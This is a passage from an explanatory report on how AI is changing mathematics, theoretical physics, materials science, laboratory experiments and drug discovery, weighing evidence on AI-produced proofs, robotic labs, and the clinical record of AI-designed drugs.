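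The case for a threshold is that problems from many fields, some of them decades old, were solved within about ten weeks, which surprised the people who knew them best. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, told AFP that he "did not see this coming at all" and doubted that any human was about to find the proof (Gulf News, *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that even Anthropic, when it announced a partial result on the hypothesis in August, said it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

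The steps of the preceding year, by contrast, look orderly. AI first found existing answers, then solved a small problem, then guessed a formula after experts had laid the groundwork. It then moved on to problems that had been stuck for a decade, and only after that to the most famous ones.

It also relied heavily on earlier human work. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint reports that Witten believes "ten Balabans" would have solved the problem by the 1990s. Yuen says the proof of his problem starts where his own paper left off. For Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster says he and Alpöge were already taking the same approach with publicly available AI tools. OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close to solving it, but denies using their work.

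The Riemann proof is the hardest to describe as finishing someone else's work. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a simpler version that uses functions instead of whole numbers, and Alpöge steered the project towards a setting where that argument might carry over. Claude then supplied a replacement for the ingredient that is hard to find among whole numbers. Alpöge expects this replacement to astonish mathematicians.

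Companies also chose the release dates.

| Result | AI finished the proof | Announcement or release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 open problems | By September | 6 October, as part of the 372 | Weeks |
| Yang–Mills existence | 9 September | 26 October | 47 days |
| Riemann hypothesis | 16 November | 20 November | 4 days |

The Yang–Mills dates come from an OpenAI statement quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. OpenAI says it waited for the Lean version. Alpöge suggested that he waited for Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November.

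These delays support the case for a threshold, because OpenAI's announcements made a short burst of solutions look longer than it was. OpenAI's model finished the Yang–Mills proof a day after the company announced its Navier–Stokes result, and by the end of that month the model had solved over 100 other problems.

Testing in batches has the opposite effect. Suppose AI's ability had grown steadily, so that each month it could solve 40 more of the 4,000 problems. A company that waited nine months and then tried them all would announce 360 solutions in a day, and outsiders would mistake steady progress for a sudden jump.

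To settle the question, researchers would need to know when someone first tried AI on each problem, which models failed, how much computing they used, and when one first succeeded. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not released data on which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve.

The companies could still run a good test by giving their older models the same 4,000 problems without web access. Those models can't have memorised the solutions, which appeared after their training ended. The newest model got results on 372 problems, or 9.3%. If the odds of success grew fivefold a year, as the earlier figures on compute and contest scores implied, a model six months older should get results on about 175 problems and a model a year older on about 80. If the older models solved only a handful, that would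 be strong evidence of a threshold.

Until someone does this, the best evidence is Jakub Pachocki's account that solutions came one after another once OpenAI upgraded its model. This suggests that AI crossed a capability threshold for precisely stated problems in mid-2026, even though its general ability didn't jump. The same model got no publishable result on more than 90% of the problems it tried, so this wasn't a completion threshold.

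### Why mathematics moved first

A mathematician can state a problem exactly, and a computer can check the answer without measuring anything. A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps small enough for a simple program to verify, so readers don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. AI can also use this check to find and fix its mistakes as it works. The Next Web reports that turning the Navier–Stokes argument into Lean code and verifying it took 17 hours (*OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*).

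The software checks that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the theorem people wanted to prove. For the Riemann hypothesis, it was easy to establish that the theorem was the right one, because Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained the official statement. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two programs confirmed that the statements matched, and that the groups behind Lean and Mathlib certified all 17 million lines within a day.

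The Yang–Mills proof was much shorter but took two weeks to check, because there was no agreed statement to compare it with. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the theorem OpenAI offered as a test was at first a bit too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work.

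A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that even for the well-known Navier–Stokes problem, the Lean code doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's.

Two parts of physics share most of these advantages. One is mathematical physics, which includes the Yang–Mills problem, where people prove theorems about existing theories. The other is calculating what an accepted theory predicts, as with the gluon formula, where people can usually check the answer with a second method or a computer simulation. But nothing like Lean can certify a proposed new law of nature. Woit makes this point when he advises readers to ignore long AI-written papers on fundamental theory. A verified proof of something new and important shows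 that a mathematics paper contains something worthwhile, however badly written it is, whereas in fundamental physics AI is good at producing work that only looks valuable.

### How theorists use AI

The physicists who calculate most report the largest changes. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas keeps AI agents running around the clock. GPT-6 Astra caught one of his wrong answers in Raju's test, and he now has it check one of his old papers each day. He told Understanding AI that it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them. A Turkish physicist reported that Claude had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours. The original took him a year and 500 pages of hand calculations.

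Juan Maldacena, a leading theoretical physicist, uses AI to search the literature and to do calculations that "in the past were maybe too long". So some of the gain from AI comes from work that nobody would otherwise have done.

AI has changed Daniel Harlow's work less. He says 95% of the work is done before there is anything to calculate, so by Amdahl's law even instant calculation would speed it up by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 5%. A physicist who spends four-fifths of a project calculating could go up to five times faster. Harlow also finds AI useful for learning ideas from neighbouring fields, so it may help with some of the other 95%.

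*Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) builds a relative of Yang–Mills theory that includes a Higgs field, in two dimensions instead of four. The team started in April 2025 and had the main ideas by February 2026. According to the paper's disclosure statement, AI proved seven technical lemmas and propositions near the end, and the team credits it with none of the new ideas. OpenAI's model finished its four-dimensional proof in September 2026. The theorems and methods differ, but in less than a year AI went from proving technical lemmas in this area to producing whole proofs.

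These habits probably explain much of the 30% rise in papers on high-energy theory between January and October. Matthew Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are badly written but contain solid science. If physicists have no more time to read than before, each paper now gets about 23% less attention. Aron Wall of Syracuse University already relies on other people to tell him which papers matter.

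The 30% is an average over ten months, and the strongest models arrived late in that period. Monthly counts would be more useful, because a steady rise from January would suggest gradual adoption, while a rise that started with a particular model would look more like a threshold.

### Quantum gravity and missing evidence

Several theories of quantum gravity can fit everything that physicists have measured so far. Reasoning alone can't choose between two theories that fit the data equally well, as Bayes' rule shows:

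odds of A over B after the data = odds before × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

If theories A and B make the data equally probable, the data don't change the odds between them, however intelligent the reasoner. To tell the theories apart directly, physicists would need particles with about 10^15 times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider.

The New York Times' *AI Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?* concludes that neither people nor AI can make major breakthroughs in physics by thinking alone. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, says that the Yang–Mills problem had a fixed target, a known strategy and a way to check each line, while quantum gravity has none of these. His colleague Kevin Goldstein expects the best theoretical physicists to be machines within five years but thinks a unified theory is highly unlikely in the near future,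 so in his view AI would cross a threshold in ability without soon completing theoretical physics.

However, the fraction in Bayes' rule equals 1 only as far as anyone has calculated. Two theories may make different predictions about existing data without anyone having noticed. Working out such predictions is the kind of task AI now does well.

Very small effects can sometimes add up to something measurable. Some ideas about quantum gravity imply that high-energy light travels very slightly slower than low-energy light. In 1998 physicists pointed out that this difference would show over astronomical distances. In 2009 a space telescope recorded a flash of gamma rays from about seven billion light years away, including one photon of 31 billion electronvolts. The simplest version of the idea slows such a photon by only a few parts in 10^18, but over that distance this would delay it by roughly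 a second. The photon arrived less than a second after the flash began, which is evidence against the simplest version. A clever idea can therefore make up for a missing accelerator, though physicists still had to wait ten years for a telescope that could test this one.

Sometimes the data for a discovery are already in an archive. In 2007, astronomers discovered fast radio bursts, which are brief, powerful radio flashes from distant galaxies, in telescope recordings from 2001. In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures*, Sarah Demers of Yale describes going back to old experiments as one of the most exciting uses of AI in particle physics. Until recently, asking a new question about old data often meant reviving obsolete computers and recovering lost code, which was too much trouble.

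Science 2.0 proposes a programme for quantum gravity along these lines. AI would reject candidate theories that contradict known results, work out what the survivors predict, and sort possible tests by the equipment they would need, from a laboratory bench to a new accelerator. Science 2.0 also warns that matches with data the AI has already seen can be luck. If each wrong theory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting some unexplained measurement by luck, an AI that tries 1,000 wrong theories has a 63% chance of finding at least one that fits. Developers would therefore have to publish how many theories they tried.

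This is a good reason to expect physicists to rule theories out faster, but it gives little support for predicting a complete theory by a particular date, because nobody knows whether the existing data contain a decisive test. Physicists have looked for one for decades, but without thousands of AI assistants that can work continuously.

### Institutions and funding

Matt von Hippel, the physicist who writes 4gravitons, gives further reasons why theorists could keep their jobs even if AI writes papers as good as Witten's, as Jared Kaplan predicts it will. He points out that universities budget separately for staff and equipment, so a cheaper machine doesn't free up a salary. Nobody has an objective measure of how good a theory paper is, so each subfield would decide for itself when to rely on AI. But he thinks politicians who already want to cut science budgets will use AI as a reason long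 before it reaches Witten's level.

His argument is stronger for jobs than for results. OpenAI didn't need a physics department's permission to work on Yang–Mills theory, and it had no career to risk on a problem that ambitious physicists avoided. Companies also choose problems because they are famous, much as von Hippel expected rich enthusiasts to do. That could leave ordinary but useful questions unanswered while AI solves famous ones.

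Von Hippel doubts that a deeper theory of particles would have any practical use in the foreseeable future, because its effects would appear only at enormous energies. Engineers need quantum mechanics to make transistors, and satellite navigation depends on general relativity, so people can see every day that those theories work. Without a practical use, even a correct theory might not persuade everyone.

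AI could still change the profession well before it replaces anyone. Students have traditionally proved their talent and built their intuition by doing long calculations, and AI now does many of those. Karch says physicists have become more guarded about their ideas, since anyone who hears one can ask an AI agent to work it out before they do. Raju has stopped taking new PhD students until he has a better sense of what their futures might look like.

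## Chemistry, materials and experimental physics: the pace of the laboratory

AI has made the search for new compounds much faster, but it has sped up the work that follows less. A theorist can often check a new formula the day it appears, but a chemist who finds a promising compound on a computer still has to make it, confirm what was made, measure its properties and, if it proves useful, produce it by the tonne.

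### From a calculation to a powder

Microsoft's MatterGen model starts with a random arrangement of atoms and rearranges them step by step into a crystal with a requested property. When that property was resistance to compression, the model generated tantalum chromium oxide, TaCr₂O₆. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) reports that chemists then made a version of the compound, and its measured resistance was within 20% of the prediction.

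The first step for any such material is to calculate whether it would be stable. Chemists compare its energy with that of everything else its atoms could form:

decomposition energy = energy of the crystal − lowest energy of any mixture of competing compounds

If the result is negative, the crystal shouldn't decompose, at least at absolute zero. AI has helped most with predicting this stability. In earlier searches, only about 1% of the candidates that researchers checked with DFT, the standard approximate method, were stable. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, raised that to over 80% with GNoME, a Google DeepMind system. They trained neural networks to predict energies, checked the best candidates with DFT, added the results to the training data and repeated the process for six rounds.

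Chemists can know that a crystal is stable without knowing how to make it. *The Future of Material Scientists in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that they have no counterpart to the Schrödinger equation for predicting whether a synthesis will work. Finding one that works often takes months or years of trial and error, according to a talk at the MACH Conference.

### GNoME and the A-Lab

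In November 2023, Nature published the GNoME paper, which predicted 2.2 million crystal structures that looked stable when checked against earlier databases. When they were also checked against one another, 381,000 still looked stable, compared with 48,000 stable structures known before. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the new structures. Nature published the paper alongside one about a robotic laboratory that could test such predictions.

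*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mixed powders, heated them and measured how the products scattered X-rays, which helps identify crystals. Software chose recipes by analogy with published ones and revised them when they failed. The robots tried 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Chemistry World noted that the team originally reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%.

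A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that two-thirds of the successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random. They also found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, conceded that a person could do that analysis better but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

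In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that by "novel" they meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data, confirmed 36 of the other 40 successes by hand and classed four as inconclusive, so the count is now 36 out of 57.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count the same result as a known material. The A-Lab is therefore good evidence that robots can make about two target compounds a day, but weak evidence that they can find new ones. Its speed is also hard to compare with a human chemist's, because 30 of the 36 compounds came from recipes modelled on the literature, and those recipes worked best when the target closely resembled a known compound.

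Slow reactions held back 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab's robots failed to make. The robots had heated their samples for only four hours. When people reground some of the samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed.

GNoME also had critics. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random and found a known structure corresponding to each. About 11% of the database contains radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which few manufacturers could use. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 public GNoME entries with compounds that chemists have reported since 1980, and found that only 3.6% shared a combination of elements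 with any of those compounds. This fits the critics' account, since GNoME mostly put unfamiliar combinations of elements into familiar kinds of structure.

### Too much order

Most of these disputes have the same physical cause. The calculations assume absolute zero and give every atom its own place. In a hot furnace, two similar elements often share places at random, because there are far more random arrangements than ordered ones. For an even mixture, this lowers the free energy for each shared place by

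*kT* × ln 2

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C that is 0.076 electronvolts. In one GNoME entry, TbSmSeO₂, two of every five atoms are terbium or samarium, which have the same charge and nearly the same size. Mixing them would lower the energy by about 0.030 electronvolts per atom. The A-Lab accepted targets that were within 0.010 electronvolts per atom of stability, so the calculations left out an effect that can be three times as large as this margin.

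MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide seems to have the same problem. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) cites a reanalysis arguing that the sample belongs to a known family of disordered oxides. *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors* (2025) reports that some samples of AI-designed superconductors were simple disordered alloys instead of the predicted compounds.

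Stronger AI hasn't removed the difficulty. In October 2026, more than 90 Claude agents took three days to find two candidate materials for a new kind of computer memory, according to *90+ агентов Claude Opus 5.5 за три дня помогли найти два магнитных полупроводника* (2026). One is an oxide in which manganese and iron atoms must alternate like the squares of a chessboard. That pattern breaks down at about 680 °C, but chemists make such oxides at 900 to 1,300 °C. The other, a relative of the pigment Prussian blue, was first made in 1999, but people overlooked its potential for decades. Nobody has yet measured the properties that would make it useful, and two methods of calculation give different answers for how much water in the crystal would spoil them. Somebody now has to make a fresh sample.

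This fault may be temporary, because developers are building models that generate disordered crystals directly. But *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025) notes that defects, deliberate impurities and the arrangement of grains also affect most useful materials, and sometimes completely determine their properties. Most generative models omit all three.

### Robot chemists in 2026

Chemistry that uses liquids is easier to automate because robots can dispense thousands of tiny samples without grinding powders. In June 2026, OpenAI and the company Molecule.one reported improving a reaction that drug chemists use but find unreliable. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, GPT-5.4 chose the reaction and suggested adding a mild oxidant, and Molecule.one's system ran 10,080 reactions. The mean yield, the share of the maximum possible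 product, rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand and got higher yields in 11.

People wrote the prompts, approved and corrected the experiments, and wrote the paper. Still, a check by hand at a larger scale is better evidence than the A-Lab's original X-ray analysis.

A second project, with Google's Gemini 4, produced a new reaction in 31 days, according to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* reports that work began on 2 October and that the AI proposed the reaction within three days. On 12 October it took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments. Most failed because two of the ingredients were incompatible, which neither the AI nor the chemists had noticed. One experiment that left out one of the two worked, and in the next round 37 of 96 attempts gave the desired product.

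Writing that plan took less than a thousandth of the 31 days, so planning faster would save almost no time. But a better model might have noticed the incompatible ingredients and avoided a round of experiments.

Work with solid materials is harder to automate. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel Conductors* (2026) describes a new A-Lab inside a sealed box, which can make battery materials that air would ruin. Its robots make the materials on their own, but X-ray and electrical measurements are only semi-automated. The company Radical AI says it can make and characterise more than 25 alloys a day (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*), though not all of them are necessarily useful. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, recommend counting attempted experiments,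 valid experiments and confirmed claims separately, because a laboratory can attempt more experiments without confirming more claims.

Investors expect much more. On 1 December 2026, Amazon committed up to $100 million to a project with Lila Sciences, which combines AI with robotic laboratories, according to Newsroom America. Semafor's *Startup launches AI physics lab to maximize data center efficiency* (2026) reports that Periodic Labs is building similar facilities and that Physical Superintelligence launched with $58 million. This funding will pay for many more experiments, but it isn't evidence that they will succeed.

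### Physics experiments that run overnight

Logan Wright of Yale designs physics experiments in which machines control every input and output, then lets AI control the machines. In one, Claude adjusts the shape of laser pulses that hit rubidium atoms and collects the data, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. Wright says Claude does a week of human work in a night, according to 72news.ru, which cites New Scientist.

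If a night is 12 hours and a working week is 40, Claude works a little over three times as fast as a person. Running the experiment around the clock for a week would produce about 14 weeks of human work. That would speed up this experiment substantially, if there are enough useful measurements left to make. But the equipment would have to run without anyone realigning a mirror or replacing a part.

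QuEra, which builds quantum computers that use atoms, tested Claude on a more routine problem. The company's lasers drift from their exact frequency, and a human expert needs five to ten minutes to restore one (eWeek, *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*). Claude wrote a conventional control program that restored the frequency in 695 of 700 trials, usually in less than six seconds (OODA Loop, *Claude-developed controller fixes quantum computer laser drift in seconds*). That is 50 to 100 times faster than the expert. However, QuEra (2026) says its commercial machine already runs more than 99% of the time, so even instant repairs would add less than 1% to its running time. Claude may save more time in setting up lasers. It found the settings for a second laser in one night, while QuEra says such work normally takes weeks (The Quantum Insider, *QuEra Uses Anthropic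 AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process*).

Other agents have made some scientific decisions during an experiment. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026), an agent calibrated a single defect in a diamond and measured how long its quantum state lasted. It then added a measurement to check a weak signal that might have come from a nearby carbon atom. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026) describes an AI system, reported in Nature Machine Intelligence in July, that sets up X-ray experiments and changes its plan when necessary.

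AI can also work out how many measurements an experiment needs. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), one agent proved that, under certain persistent errors, *L*² + 1 measurements are the fewest that can calibrate sequences of up to *L* control pulses, or 101 measurements for up to ten pulses. Any further measurements would only provide a check against noise.

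Experimental results are still harder to check than proofs. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) point out that noise and the quirks of a particular apparatus can mislead an agent, and that no equivalent of Lean exists to catch the mistake. Their agents did useful work in all six projects. One calibrated a working magnetic resonance spectrometer to a precision of about one hertz. Another designed a sequence of control pulses that performed more than ten times better than published ones, but only in simulation.

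### Where simulation can replace experiments

The company SandboxAQ used about 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to run 13.5 million DFT calculations on catalysts, an average of nearly two minutes each. SandboxAQ (2026) says the AI model it trained on the results is up to 20,000 times faster. At that speed, one processor could do a million calculations in an hour and a half instead of more than three years.

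The model inherits DFT's errors, which can be large. For example, the A-Lab failed to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆. All its attempts produced LaMnO₃ instead, which chemists make routinely but DFT wrongly rates as very unstable (by 0.12 electronvolts per atom). More accurate quantum calculations can correct some of these errors, and cheap computing makes such calculations affordable for more materials.

Weather forecasting has gone further because AI can learn from weather records instead of approximate equations. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model published in 2023, learned from about four decades of these records and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Forecasters also learn within days whether a prediction was right. Geologists have no comparable record of large earthquakes, which may strike a given fault only once in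 several centuries.

In fusion research, AI has so far taken over some of the work around experiments, but the experiments still have to be run. At General Atomics in California, a model now finds the settings for high-power laser pulses, replacing what SDSC (2026) describes as tedious manual calibration.

### Instruments, ageing and factories

Many experimenters have to wait for time on shared instruments. Smidt notes that the bottleneck in studying a material may be a few hours on a single synchrotron, a building-sized machine that produces intense X-rays. In a recent round of applications for the James Webb Space Telescope, astronomers asked for about nine times as many hours as were available. AI that makes proposals easier to write will probably lengthen the queue.

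AI can get more out of existing instruments. It already helps to steady the mirrors and lasers of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave detectors. If such improvements let LIGO detect collisions 10% further away, it would cover about a third more space (1.1³ = 1.33) and record proportionally more events. Smidt also describes an AI search that found dozens of detector designs more sensitive than the planned next generation. But someone would have to pay for them and solve the engineering problems, which can take many years. ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, is due to start full fusion experiments in 2039, according to the schedule its managers announced in 2024.

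Other experiments are slow because the process itself is slow, as with corrosion or the ageing of a battery. Engineers speed these up with heat, using the rule

rate ∝ e^(−*E*/*kT*)

where *E* is the energy barrier that the damaging reaction must overcome. With a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a material ages 96 times faster at 85 °C than at 25 °C, so a test of ten weeks or so can stand in for 20 years. If the barrier is really 0.5 electronvolts, the same test covers only about five years. Heat can also start reactions that would never happen in normal use. A company that wants a bridge coating to last for decades therefore can't rely on the short test alone.

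AI can shorten some of these tests by predicting the result early. Xu and colleagues cite a study that took 16 days to screen 224 ways of fast-charging a battery. Testing each one until the battery wore out would have taken over 500 days. The researchers trained a model to estimate a battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges, so they didn't have to wear out most of the batteries. This works for familiar types of battery because similar ones have already been run to failure. For a completely new type, researchers must first collect that data.

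The last step is manufacturing. A new industrial catalyst takes 15 to 20 years to reach the market, according to AZoM's *Combining AI and Automation to Revolutionize Industrial Catalyst Engineering*. A project at Argonne National Laboratory aims to cut this to under five years with AI, robots and pilot plants. Faster discovery alone won't be enough to reach that goal. If finding the catalyst took half of an 18-year programme, finding it instantly would still leave nine years of work. Companies may move faster when a new material works with equipment they already have.

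### What could change by 2031

A prediction that AI will transform the physical sciences in three to five years covers the period up to the end of 2031. How long one round of an experiment takes is a rough guide to which fields could change by then. Five years is enough time for about 1,800 rounds if each takes a day, 60 if each takes a month, and only two if each takes two years. AI can plan each round better, but it can learn only from finished rounds.

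| Field | Plausible by 2029–2031 | Likely to take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | Fast, accurate calculations for most ordinary molecules and crystals | Materials whose electrons interact strongly, such as cuprates |
| Laboratory chemistry | Robots that find and improve reactions in weeks | Large-scale production |
| Materials science | Many more samples made and tested, and some products that existing factories can make | Materials that need new factories or decades of proven durability |
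| Small-scale physics | Experiments that run day and night, with perhaps ten times as much data | New kinds of instrument |
| Astronomy and particle physics | Discoveries in existing data | Answers that need a new telescope or accelerator |
| Earth sciences | Better and cheaper weather forecasts | Tests of predictions about earthquakes and ice sheets |
| Fusion | Quicker tuning and design | A commercial power station |

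Quantum chemistry and small-scale physics are the most likely to see a jump in the rate of progress, because computers can already control much of the work. Materials science is the hardest to predict. Its researchers can run far more experiments than astronomers can build telescopes, and much of the new investment is going into robotic laboratories, but since 2023 the field has produced many more predicted materials than useful ones.

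An early test is due soon. Fernholz reports that before Discovered Materials announced its prizes, it gave leading AI models several days on each of its five problems, and they made little progress. Yet Sridhar is now more confident that the company itself will find an industrially useful material in less than a year.

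## Medicines: what AI has changed between the molecule and the patient

AI has cut the search for some new drugs from years to months, but getting a drug through human trials has recently been taking longer. Doctors can't speed up a patient's disease the way engineers can heat a battery to make it age faster. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The FDA's decision on the leading candidate is due early in 2027.

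### The drugs that have gone furthest

| Drug and disease | What computation did | Main trial | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped design a molecule for a known target | Phase 3, 693 and 1,108 patients, against placebo and an older pill | Succeeded; FDA decision due early 2027 |
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Picked the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3, 320 patients, against placebo | Began September 2026 |
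| Mprosevir, COVID-19 | Narrowed about 100 candidates to nine | Phase 3, 1,350 patients, against placebo | Conditional approval in China |
| Baricitinib, COVID-19 | Suggested a new use for an arthritis drug | 8,156 hospital patients, against usual care | FDA approval in 2022 |
| REC-994, malformed blood vessels in the brain | Suggested a new use for a known molecule | Phase 2, 62 patients, against placebo | Dropped in 2025 |

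Zasocitinib is a daily psoriasis pill that blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals. Takeda, which owns it, ran two large trials in 21 countries. In the smaller trial, doctors rated skin as clear or almost clear after 16 weeks in 71% of patients on zasocitinib, 32% on the older pill apremilast and 11% on placebo. The larger trial gave nearly the same figures. In a separate comparison with Sotyktu, a rival pill that targets the same enzyme, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in over 35% of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*.

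This is good evidence that computation can help chemists design a better molecule, but much weaker evidence that AI can work out which protein a drug should target, because Sotyktu had already shown that blocking TYK2 works. People dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, since its discoverer, Nimbus Therapeutics, relied on physics simulations as well as machine learning. The pill controls psoriasis but does not cure it.

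Rentosertib is a better test of AI. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule, according to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and that existing drugs only slow. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, says nobody had linked TNIK to scarring before.

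The early results are promising but limited. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* describes a 12-week trial in 71 patients. By the end, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 less. But each group had only 17 or 18 people. The published confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 125 millilitres on the 119-millilitre difference between the two groups, so chance could explain it.

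*The expanding role of artificial intelligence in personalised medicine* puts rentosertib's discovery at 18 months instead of the usual six years. AI didn't shorten human testing, which will take about eight years, from late 2021 until the current trial ends at the end of 2029.

Whether regulators elsewhere have approved an AI drug depends on what counts as one. Researchers at Westlake University in Hangzhou found Mprosevir by starting with 49 billion compounds, each tagged with identifying DNA. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that this technique left just over 100 candidates, from which an AI model picked nine in days. The DNA technique therefore narrowed the field by a factor of nearly 500 million and the AI by a factor of about 11, although AI also helped refine the final molecule.

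In early 2020, the company BenevolentAI used its software to search the medical literature and suggested that baricitinib, an arthritis drug, might help against COVID-19. In the British RECOVERY trial, 12% of hospital patients who took it died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who didn't. AI deserves credit for the idea, but chemists had designed the drug years earlier and doctors already knew a lot about its safety.

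### Failures and late starters

Recursion, an American company, found REC-994 by using software to compare microscope images of diseased cells before and after treatment. Patients tolerated the drug for a year, and brain scans suggested that the higher dose might be shrinking their lesions. Longer follow-up didn't confirm this, so Recursion dropped the drug. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists other setbacks, including a cancer programme that Exscientia stopped after a competitor's data suggested it wouldn't work well enough. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) adds a drug for the nerve disease ALS that didn't get past an early trial. Verge Genomics had used AI to find the drug's target.

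These drugs failed or stalled mainly because they didn't help patients enough, but a drug can also prove unsafe. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, notes that Schrödinger halted a drug in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths. Nimbus had used Schrödinger's simulation software to design zasocitinib.

Isomorphic Labs still has no drug in human trials, but several of its drugs for cancer and immune diseases are in the last studies that regulators require before such trials, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. The company hopes to start its first trial by the end of 2026. Even if it does, phase 2 results are unlikely before 2028.

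### What the success rates measure

In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues examined 75 compounds that AI-focused companies had put into trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports the study's success counts as 21 of 24 compounds in phase 1 and four of ten in phase 2.

The phase 1 rate of 87.5% is well above the historical norm of about half. ProMarket calls the phase 2 rate of 40% ordinary for the industry, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites an analysis that counts it as an improvement on an industry average of 29%. Ten drugs are too few to settle this. The 95% confidence interval for four successes in ten runs from 12% to 74%, so the true rate could be less than half the 29% average or more than double it.

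Newer figures haven't resolved the question. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives AI companies a phase 2 success rate of 45%, against the same 29%, but describes the data as limited. The research firm IQVIA made a fairer comparison by matching small companies that use AI with similar ones that don't, and checking that AI had been involved. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that the AI group succeeded 75% of the time in phase 1 and about as often as its peers in phase 2. Too few of its drugs had finished phase 3 to analyse.

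Insilico's chief scientific officer, Ren Feng, agrees that AI drugs haven't yet shown a higher clinical success rate, though he has a commercial interest in claiming they have. He told City News Service (*AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, 2026) that the main reason is that too few have completed late-stage trials.

The pattern makes sense because the two phases test different things. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that phase 1 mostly tests whether the body absorbs the molecule properly and tolerates it. Phase 2 tests whether acting on a particular target helps patients, so an excellent molecule can still fail if its target is the wrong one. Even the phase 1 advantage might partly reflect caution, since *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI companies work on familiar biology and chemistry,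 where safety problems are less likely.

The trade group BIO averaged drugs' success rates at each stage for 2011 to 2020. Multiplying those rates gives the share of drugs entering human trials that eventually win approval.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Review | Approved overall |
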